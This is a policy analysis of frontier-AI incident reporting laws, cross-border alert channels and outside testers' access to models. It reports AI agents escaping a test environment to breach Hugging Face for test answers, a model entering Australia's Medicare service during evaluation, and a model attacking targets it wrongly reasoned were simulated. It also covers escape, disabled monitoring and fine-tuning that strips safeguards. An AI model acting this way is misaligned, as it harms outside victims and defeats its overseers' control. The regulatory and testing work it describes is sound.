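SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the breach. It defined incidents as events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. A test based on risk catches failures before they do much damage. However, developers have to judge how much an event raised the risk, and honest companies may disagree. Harm is easier to establish, but a test that requires harm on California's scale produces a warning too late to help the victims.

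California could fix this definition of "critical safety incident", but the yearly review that SB 53 sets up does not cover it. In that review, the state's Department of Technology considers whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

### The rules side by side

New York and Illinois mostly copied California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four clauses. An amendment signed in March brought the Act, including some key definitions, closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's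 *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which a senator filed in May to replace the bill's entire text, so anyone borrowing the wording should check it against the enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines, including one for serious cybersecurity breaches.

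| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 (May 2026 text) | EU AI Act and 2025 Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Act's duties on these models in force since August 2025; Code voluntary |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
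| Triggers | Injury or death after tampering with weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
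| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt; yearly summary from 2028 | Exempt; yearly summary from 2029 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
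| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's law would not have required a report of the Hugging Face breach even if it had been in force, because its definition leaves out such an event. A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days matters only for events that the definition covers. Under the European rules, it is arguable whether the breach did "serious harm to property", but the Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025.

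Under the three state laws, every developer above the compute threshold must report incidents, but only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, can be fined for failing to. A new company with a powerful model but little revenue therefore can't be fined for not reporting. The fines are also small. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue, while the European ceiling is at least 3%.

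A shared definition should therefore have two independent triggers. One is serious harm, with a threshold far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The other is loss of control, meaning that a model gets into outside systems without permission, escapes the environment its developer confined it to, or disables the means of monitoring or stopping it. The breach would meet the second trigger whatever damage it did, so nobody would have to estimate what the stolen test answers were worth before deciding whether to report it.

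### Whether near misses count

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident differently in its whistleblower and reporting sections. Theft of a model's weights counts in the whistleblower section if it causes property damage, while the reporting section requires death or injury. Neither definition includes near misses. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine other safety-critical industries, define an incident to include events that could have done harm but did not. The first recommendation in GovAI's brief is mandatory reporting of near misses.

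Developers object that overly broad definitions would produce so many trivial reports that officials would miss the serious ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, makes this argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It adds that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, so nobody could compare the results. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses better than mandatory reporting does. It also fears that companies will share less with each other if what they share can trigger a legal duty to report.

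The concern about volume is reasonable, but it depends on which near misses count. Suppose ten developers each have three incidents a year, 50 events in which a model beat one safeguard and only the last one stopped it, and 20,000 minor anomalies, such as a blocked request to open a file. Suppose too that the receiving office has five analysts, who spend two working days on each report and so can handle about 550 a year. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are the point:

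| What developers must report | Reports a year |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | 30 |
| Incidents, and near misses that only the last safeguard stopped | 530 |
| Everything, including minor anomalies | 200,530 |

The office can barely handle the near-miss reports, and it would need more than 350 times as many analysts to read the anomaly reports as well. The volume is so high because phrases like "any anomaly" or "any event that could have led to harm" cover almost everything a model does wrong.

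American aviation rules list the incidents that aircraft operators must report to investigators immediately. The list includes certain near misses, such as when a crew had to obey a collision warning to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. Pilots and others can report lesser problems in confidence to a voluntary scheme run by NASA. A similar list for AI might include cases where a model tried to copy its own weights elsewhere, switch off its monitoring or reach outside systems without permission, and only the last safeguard, an outsider or luck prevented harm.

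The Hugging Face breach is some evidence that near misses teach a lot, though not that they teach the most. By the standard of the state laws it was a near miss, since the agents did what the catastrophic-risk clause describes but caused a tiny fraction of the damage. GovAI reports that limited, voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including this one, produced concrete lessons for building safer systems but left important questions open. A one-paragraph notice that a safeguard stopped something would have taught much less, so the industry's complaint may be justified if a rule requires near-miss reports without funding investigations.

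A practical weakness of the Forum's alternative is that near misses reported only through it would reach OpenAI's competitors before any public authority. The Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement to share safety information since March 2025, and the Forum says this has led to security improvements at member firms. But the sharing has so far been a pilot among those six companies. In May 2026 the Forum was still only exploring how to include governments, and a victim like Hugging Face is not a member.

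There is no sign yet that California is being flooded with reports. The first yearly summary from the Office of Emergency Services, due from 1 January 2027, should give some idea of how many reports the narrow definition produces. If the number is close to zero in a year when AI agents broke into several companies, the state has more reason to worry about missing reports than about trivial ones.

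A drafter can also split the duty so that developers report the listed near misses individually and send quarterly counts of the rest, by type. The state laws already require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models, every three months unless another schedule applies, so developers could include the counts with those summaries.

### Training, testing and internal use

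Early thinking about incident reporting focused on released products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommended "adverse event reporting" to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. The preamble to SB 53 repeats the idea. This focus made sense when a model could do little until customers used it, but the OpenAI agents did their damage in a test, before any customer was involved.

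SB 53 does not exempt internal use, and its report form includes a question about whether an incident was "associated with internal use". But two details limit its coverage of models before release. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so, read literally, a model that breaks out of its environment after two thirds of that many operations is not yet a frontier model. The deception clause also has the exception for tests.

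The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. A developer can therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it uses only internally, at least until it sells a product built on that model.

GovAI's second recommendation is to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for this is strong, because developers keep their newest models in-house for weeks or months and may give them wide access to company systems. But red-teamers make models misbehave on purpose, and if every successful session counted as a reportable incident, developers would have a reason to test less.

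A developer should treat a test as an incident if the model affects a system or a person outside the test environment, whatever the test was for. This applies even if the test was about hacking or someone had deliberately switched off safeguards. Lying, writing malware or attacking a dummy network inside the environment is a test result. The same rule works when someone else is running the model, as the UK AI Security Institute was in a July 2026 test that reached a real software project. The tester should then report as well as the developer, because each has records that the other lacks.

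Developers should have to report training incidents from the start of the run. A developer that plans to pass the compute threshold knows this from the start, and SB 53 already treats a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model as a frontier developer. The definition of an incident should use the same wording so that it covers models still in training.

### Setting the deadline

All three state laws have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so New York's 72-hour deadline differs less from the tiered deadlines in California and Europe than CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests. The developer may make the 24-hour report to any suitable authority, such as the police, so the office that collects incident reports may learn of the most urgent cases after another authority does.

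In Europe, a developer that follows the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Allowing more time to report a death than a breach makes sense if fast reporting is meant to prevent further harm, since an attack on a power grid or a network can spread within hours.

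When the clock starts matters as much as its length. Suppose agents break into a company on day 0. Their developer works out on day 5 that the agents are its own, and its lawyers conclude on day 12 that the event meets the legal definition. If every law covered the event, the latest dates for a report would be:

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Day 5, with a reasonable belief | Day 8 |
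| EU Code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Day 5, on learning of the model's involvement | Day 10 |
| California, 15 days | Day 5, if "discovering" means learning the facts | Day 20 |
| California, 15 days | Day 12, if it means concluding that the event qualifies | Day 27 |

In this example, California's wording leaves a week of doubt about when the clock starts, and a slow legal review would add to it. "Reasonable belief" is the better trigger because a developer cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. But none of the clocks starts on day 0, when only the victim may know of the break-in. The state laws partly address this by letting the public file reports, although the offices must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. A report from a company that an AI agent has attacked deserves the same attention as one from a developer.

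The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the developer has already found the cause. The answer is to ask for less at first. The state laws let a developer amend its report later but do not require it to. The Code does require more: updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A shared rule could combine the two approaches:

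| Event | First notice after reasonable belief | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Model active in outside systems, or still out of control | 72 hours | Same |
| Other incidents, already contained | 15 days | Final report within 60 days |
| Listed near misses | 15 days | Only if the recipient asks |
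| Other near misses | Counts every quarter | None |

The Hugging Face breach would have gone in the second row, even though Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion. This is because OpenAI could not yet know, when it first recognised its own agents in Hugging Face's network, whether they had got into any others.

### What should follow a report

Even in the EU, where OpenAI did report, the rules did not require an independent investigation, or require the company to routinely share what it learned with other developers. California's office must review reports, but SB 53 does not require it to investigate them. The office's yearly summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so a rival with the same weakness in its test environment would learn little from it.

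GovAI's five other recommendations deal with this stage:

- Governments should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Investigators and victims should be able to trace an AI agent more reliably to whoever is responsible for it. This might have shortened the delay in the Hugging Face case.
- The law should specify which data developers have to keep. SB 53 makes them keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but has no such rule for the logs that would show what an agent did.
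- Governments should pilot safe harbours, which protect developers that report early and candidly.
- Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, someone should check that they did, and the lessons should go to the whole industry.

Independent investigation is the most valuable of these and the hardest to provide. Investigators would need rare skills, the developer's logs and permission to see an unreleased model. An international body could not investigate every report, but it could ask members to investigate any incident that affected another member's territory and to let an expert from the affected country take part.

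In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to the law as it stands. Acting too early can lock in bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed, and they see SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems. The law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives the state the means to check. Singer and colleagues call this a critical first step but say that California will need to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. They also say that how officials triage incident information is one of the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

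The two documents agree more than their tone suggests. Singer and colleagues expect break-ins by AI models to become more frequent and more consequential, which strengthens GovAI's argument for a wider duty to report. It also makes triage more urgent, because an office that cannot sort 500 reports will not be able to handle 5,000. A drafter who takes both documents seriously would widen the definition and fund the analysts needed to sort the reports. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

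### A minimum report that countries could share

State laws in Illinois, California and New York already require the same contents in an incident report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists them for Illinois: the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Such a report is quick to fill in, but a foreign government could not tell from it which model was involved, whether the danger was over or whether anyone in its own country was affected.

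*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes standard components for mandatory reports and recommends that voluntary and citizen reports draw on them too. Their earlier brief, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), called for one system covering all three kinds of report. If everyone used the same form, an official could match a victim's report with a developer's. Matching reports this way might have identified the agents sooner in the Hugging Face case.

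The following set is small enough for a 72-hour deadline. The last column shows how OpenAI might have filled it in.

| Field | What to enter | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Name, role (developer, tester, victim or other) and a contact who can answer at any hour | OpenAI, developer |
| Dates | When the event began, when someone noticed it, and when the reporter connected it to the model | July 2026, with several days between the last two |
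| Model | Name or internal code name, version, and whether it is in training, unreleased or released | The OpenAI models under test |
| Setting | Training, testing, internal use or public use, and which safeguards were off | Internal cybersecurity test |
| Event | A few plain sentences | Agents left the test environment and entered another company's systems to get test answers |
| Trigger | Serious harm, loss of control or listed near miss | Loss of control |
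| Harm | People hurt, systems affected, estimated cost, and "unknown" where that is the truth | Intrusion and theft of data; cost unknown |
| Places affected | Countries where victims or affected systems are | Those where Hugging Face runs the affected systems |
| Status | Contained or continuing, and whether other developers may have the same weakness | Contained by the victim; other test environments may be exposed |
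| Others told | Authorities and victims already informed | EU authorities; Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement |
| Handling | Who may see the report, and when it can become public | Members only until the weakness is fixed |

The final report would add the cause, the records the developer has kept, the repairs and their dates, and a paragraph of advice for other developers. Each country could ask for more under its own law, but it would have to accept these fields in this order so that a developer could send one notice to several governments on the same day.

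The form has no field for the method of intrusion because the recipients may include a dozen governments with very different security standards. A description precise enough to reproduce the attack should go only to those who need it to protect their own systems.

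## Passing incident reports between governments

Developers send incident reports to an authority in their own country, and most AI reporting laws have no procedure for sharing these reports abroad. California's SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to forward reports to the federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments.

An AI incident may well cause harm outside the developer's own country. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. No American AI law required anyone to warn the Australian government.

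An authority that holds an incident report has to decide whether another country needs to know, what to remove before sharing it and whom to call. The recipient needs to know what it may do with the information, and the two countries have to agree on who investigates. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for such alerts but have published few details.

### The US-China incident channel

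On 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Four months later, on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and then said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky reported. Bessent described it as a line of communication, not a treaty. Chinese officials confirmed only that AI had been discussed, and Stanciuc noted that the official Chinese account did not address the proposal. China's commerce ministry then said that the two governments had held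 their first AI dialogue during the same trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade mechanism.

The United States and China announced an agreement on AI at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet of 25 September included a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The fact sheet also included a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), included both the channel and the dialogue and gave the same month for the meeting. Separately,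 the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 28 September a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington about AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, and that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the prepared text, describes the channel as a way for either nation to promptly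 alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models".

It is unclear whether the November round took place. A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer communication on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions a round of the dialogue or the opening of the channel, though officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

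| Question | What the two governments have said in public |
|---|---|
| Which incidents call for an alert? | Bessent in September: those that could affect national security. Bessent in November: "serious incidents". China: "AI-related incidents" |
| Is an alert compulsory? | Nothing |
| How fast must it come? | "Promptly", in the summary of Bessent's speech |
| Who sends and receives it? | Nothing |
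| What must the recipient do? | Nothing |
| Is the channel open? | They have agreed to set it up, and have not announced that it is working |

Read literally, the wording about a nation's own models covers an American warning about an American model, but not an American warning that a Chinese model is loose in American networks. Victims noticed the Hugging Face intrusion before the developer did, so governments should be able to use the channel to ask about incidents that may involve another country's models, as well as to report incidents involving their own.

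It is also unclear who would receive an incident report. Bessent leads for the United States because the dialogue came out of trade talks, but Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's staff is small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI security institute, has the most expertise in testing models but cannot order a developer to do anything. China also has no evaluator of frontier models with clear authority. An alert may therefore reach an official who has the authority to act on it but lacks the expertise to understand it.

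### The case for a voluntary channel

The fullest public design, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, predates Washington's proposal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published its provisional recommendations soon after the May summit. The channel would be bilateral, because the two countries lead in AI and more participants would bring more agendas. It would carry only technical facts about incidents. Neither side would have to send anything, and a message would not commit either side to act. Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like regulation.

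An incident, for this purpose, is a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent large-scale response. Examples include stolen model weights spreading across networks worldwide and a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified, since one company contained it. The channel would also exclude clearly hostile acts by a state. That exclusion is sensible once everyone knows who was responsible, but nobody may know in the first hours, when a message that a runaway test caused an intrusion could be the most valuable one the channel carries. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

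Existing lines are poor substitutes for an AI channel. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice. Chinese officials did not answer the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a collision between American and Chinese aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Karson and Koh conclude from this record that civilian agencies should run the AI channel, because military contacts are often cut first in a political dispute, and that officials should use it for routine exchanges so that it still works in an emergency. They suggest that the State Department and CAISI run the American side, and that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, run the Chinese side.

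Trade negotiators, who have handled the matter so far, are also civilians and have the presidents' attention. But they manage a tariff truce that the two governments renew every few months, and an alert system should not lapse if the truce does.

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote two analysts who think a channel is feasible even between rivals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues that the two sides need only acknowledge their shared vulnerabilities and don't need strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that a channel is easily achievable but doubts whether the two sides will use it well. Lim and Kok add that the plan leaves out the private sector, which is a serious gap because companies will usually know about an incident first.

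### What a duty to report would add

If reporting is a condition of membership, a country that kept quiet about a qualifying incident would be in breach and could lose access to confidential reports or other benefits. Because of that risk, a country's silence is some evidence that it has had no qualifying incident.

When reporting is voluntary, a lack of reports is weak evidence that no incident occurred. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 20% chance of a serious incident in another country in a given quarter, and that its government would voluntarily report 30% of such incidents. If the quarter passes without a report, the chance that an incident occurred is still about 15%. If a duty to report raised the reporting rate to 80%, that chance would be about 5%.

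The gain disappears if the duty fails to raise the reporting rate. Officials who expect a penalty may argue that an event fell just below the threshold, or avoid asking their companies awkward questions. A duty also needs an agreed definition of an incident and domestic reporting laws, which can take years. Karson and Koh concede that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but would start anyway, since governments can share whatever they know through a voluntary channel. They also worry that China might demand concessions for taking part. Neither side has much to bargain with if both want the channel for their own protection, but making reporting a condition of membership encourages bargaining.

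A bilateral channel excludes other countries. It would not have warned Australia about the intrusion into its Medicare service, and it gives a country like Kenya or Singapore no right to be told about incidents. But the two designs are compatible. The United States and China could keep their voluntary channel while members of a wider body accept a duty to report, and either power could later join that body using the same report form.

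### Three older duties to notify

In other fields, governments have accepted duties to notify each other under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the International Health Regulations of 2005, and Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | Air accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material has crossed a border or may do so, and could matter for radiological safety in another state | An event meets at least two of four criteria: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always count | An accident or serious incident involving an aircraft |
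| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of the national assessment | "With a minimum of delay" |
| Recipient | States that are or may be affected, and the IAEA | World Health Organization (WHO) | States where the aircraft is registered and where its operator, designer and manufacturer are based; for larger aircraft, also the UN aviation agency |

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected fallout. States adopted the nuclear convention in response five months later. Its weakness showed in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and named Russia's Mayak complex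 as a likely source, which Russia denied. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the convention's reporting requirement arguably did not apply.

The comparison with AI fails because AI incidents can be harder to detect from abroad. Radioactive material drifts across borders and sets off instruments there, so a state that conceals a large release can expect its neighbours to find out. A model that escapes its developer's control may go unnoticed abroad until it attacks something. The convention does offer a useful precedent for military systems, which governments would be reluctant to include in any AI reporting duty. It makes notification voluntary for accidents outside its mandatory scope, such as those involving nuclear weapons.

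The health rules are more precise, but they give a government up to 48 hours to assess an urgent event before the 24-hour deadline for notifying the WHO begins. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission rather than from a notification. The WHO asked for verification the next day, and Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January, although the rules require a first reply within 24 hours. The rules still helped, because they allow the WHO to act on information from other sources and question the government concerned. A body that receives AI incident reports should have the same power.

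Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that reports an AI incident might likewise fear a ban on its companies' products. Unlike a virus, an AI model can have an owner with trade secrets. Any good laboratory can identify a virus from a sample, but a government that finds an AI agent in its networks may be unable to tell whose model it is.

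Annex 13 is the best guide to investigation. The country where an aircraft accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture may each send a representative. The sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The lead country may delegate the investigation, as Ukraine did in 2014 after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over a part of its territory where it was at war. Most of the dead were Dutch, and the Dutch Safety Board took on the investigation and published its final report 15 months after the crash.

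The system fails when the lead country is responsible for the deaths and keeps the investigation to itself. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and Iran denied it for three days. Iran also led the inquiry, and the rules gave Canada only a limited role, although it had lost dozens of citizens. Canada's Transportation Safety Board complained that the final report did not explain the underlying causes.

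An AI incident may cause harm in one country while the evidence is in another. In aviation, the wreckage usually lies where the accident happened, so the country that leads the inquiry also controls the evidence.

### A procedure for AI reports

These precedents suggest how to handle an AI report once a national authority has it.

The facts on the report form should determine which governments the home authority must notify, because the authority has reasons to keep quiet, such as sparing a national company embarrassment. It would have to notify every member country where the form lists victims or affected systems, and all members if the model is still out of control or if other developers may have the same weakness. It could withhold details for security reasons but not the fact that an incident had occurred.

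How quickly the affected country hears of an incident depends on how much checking comes first. Suppose a developer reports a break-in on day 8, the New York deadline in the earlier example. If the home authority then took the 72 hours that the health rules allow for assessment and notice, the affected country would hear on day 11. If the authority instead forwarded the first notice within 24 hours without assessing it, the country would hear by day 9. If the developer had to file with both countries at once, it would hear on day 8. An unassessed notice will sometimes be wrong, but having to correct it does less harm than a three-day delay.

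**Removing sensitive material.** The report form already omits the method of intrusion. The first notice sent abroad should also omit individuals' names and, unless the victim agrees, the victim's name. It should keep details that defenders abroad can search for, such as the network addresses and accounts the agents used. Annex 13 forbids delaying a notification because information is incomplete, and the same rule for AI alerts would prevent a slow review from holding them up. The sender can mark gaps and fill them later.

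Both the nuclear convention and the health rules require every country to name a contact point that is available at all times. An AI contact point needs both a duty officer and an on-call engineer, and the authority to wake the people who run threatened systems. Monthly test messages would show whether anyone answers and would give officials the routine contact that Karson and Koh recommend.

Under the nuclear convention, countries that receive an incident report may use the information without restriction unless the sender provided it in confidence. The health rules are stricter, and the WHO generally does not share a country's notification with other countries until it has confirmed international spread or another listed condition is met, such as the country's inability to contain the outbreak. An AI rule could let recipients search their own networks, warn the operators of threatened systems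 and ask the sender questions. The sender would have to give a first reply within 24 hours. Recipients could not publish the report or give it to their own AI companies for commercial use. They could share it more widely if the sender agreed or if the incident was still spreading.

Members might also promise not to restrict a country's AI products solely because it sent a report. They would still have to be free to block a dangerous model.

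The Medicare case shows how the aviation rule on investigations would need to change. Under that rule, Australia would lead because the intrusion happened there, and it could examine its own servers. But only OpenAI's records in the United States could show what the model had been told to do and which safeguards failed. The two countries should therefore share the lead. The developer's home country should be obliged to preserve those records from the moment it learns of the incident and to let the affected country's experts question the engineers. Under Annex 13, a preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible, and both deadlines would suit AI incidents.

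If the model belonged to an army or a ministry, its government would be investigating itself, as Iran did. Members could agree in advance to let a third country investigate instead. The United States and China are unlikely to accept this for military systems soon, but smaller members might, and companies could agree to it in their contracts with a technical safety body.

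## Giving outside testers access to models

A testing condition lets outsiders examine a model and question its developers while there is still time to prevent an incident. But a rule that only requires developers to "allow independent testing" lets them decide how much the testers see, so a developer could comply by giving a tester an account on its public chatbot.

### What each access level shows

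The argument about access goes back to Casper, Kolt and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, outside testers of the leading models could do little more than send questions and read the answers, which is called black-box access. Casper and colleagues compared this with white-box access, which lets testers inspect and alter a model's internal workings, and with access to the developer's code, data, documents and own test results. They concluded that deeper access allows far more scrutiny, and that interpreting a test result properly requires knowing what access the tester had.

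Some auditors disagreed. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe, a commercial black-box auditor attributed the paper's position to academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and lists its advantages: it produces evidence about how the system behaves in practice, works whatever is inside the model, and carries less risk than deeper access. These are good arguments when auditors are testing whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men, because the tool's outputs are themselves the harm. But testers of frontier models are usually looking for rarer failures, such as those that only a determined attacker would bring out.

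Testers who query the public model can see how the product responds to its users. If a tester gets it to write working malware, the failure is real and the developer can reproduce it. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. If 10,000 requests produce no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), so a million similar requests a day could produce about 300 harmful answers. This estimate assumes that the tester's requests resemble those of other users, but attackers look for requests that testers didn't try.

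When a model refuses a request, outside testers also can't tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter hid it, because developers surround their models with filters that block some requests and answers. To settle this, a developer can supply a version without the filters, and ideally without the training that makes the model refuse. Testers can then measure what the model would do for someone who got past every safeguard. They still need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past. According to the AI Security Institute, Singapore's institute has also published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic surroundings.

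Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary of it. With the full text, and logs of what an agent did, testers can see why a run failed. An agent that never found a way into a test server is less worrying than one that was nearly in when its time ran out, though both score zero. But a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that this Anthropic model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

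Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid language models' safety measures. A tester with fine-tuning access can find out how much effort it takes to restore an ability that the developer tried to remove. This is close to essential for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it. For a closed model, it shows what a thief or a customer with fine-tuning rights could make the model do, which may be very different from what the released product does. Even if a tester fails to restore an ability in two weeks, someone with a larger budget may still succeed.

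Testers with access to a model's internal parameters can calculate some of what they would otherwise have to guess. They can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, and have a program use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. This is harder with text than with images, since a program can change a pixel slightly but not a word. Testers can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. A tester who can only ask questions can collect cases in which the model treats conservatives and liberals alike. If an analysis of the model's internal activity finds no sign of the user's politics, that is stronger evidence against sycophancy, because the model has nothing on which to base the pandering. But nobody can yet establish from a frontier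 model's parameters that it is safe in general.

Testers can examine a model without taking away a copy of its parameters. They can send their programs to the developer's servers and get back only the results, perhaps after practising on a mock model, or they can work in a secure room on the developer's site. With remote access, some harmless-looking results would let a tester reconstruct the parameters, so the developer must be able to object to particular requests. Because it could also use objections to block a test it dislikes, a third party needs to settle disputes. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for this.

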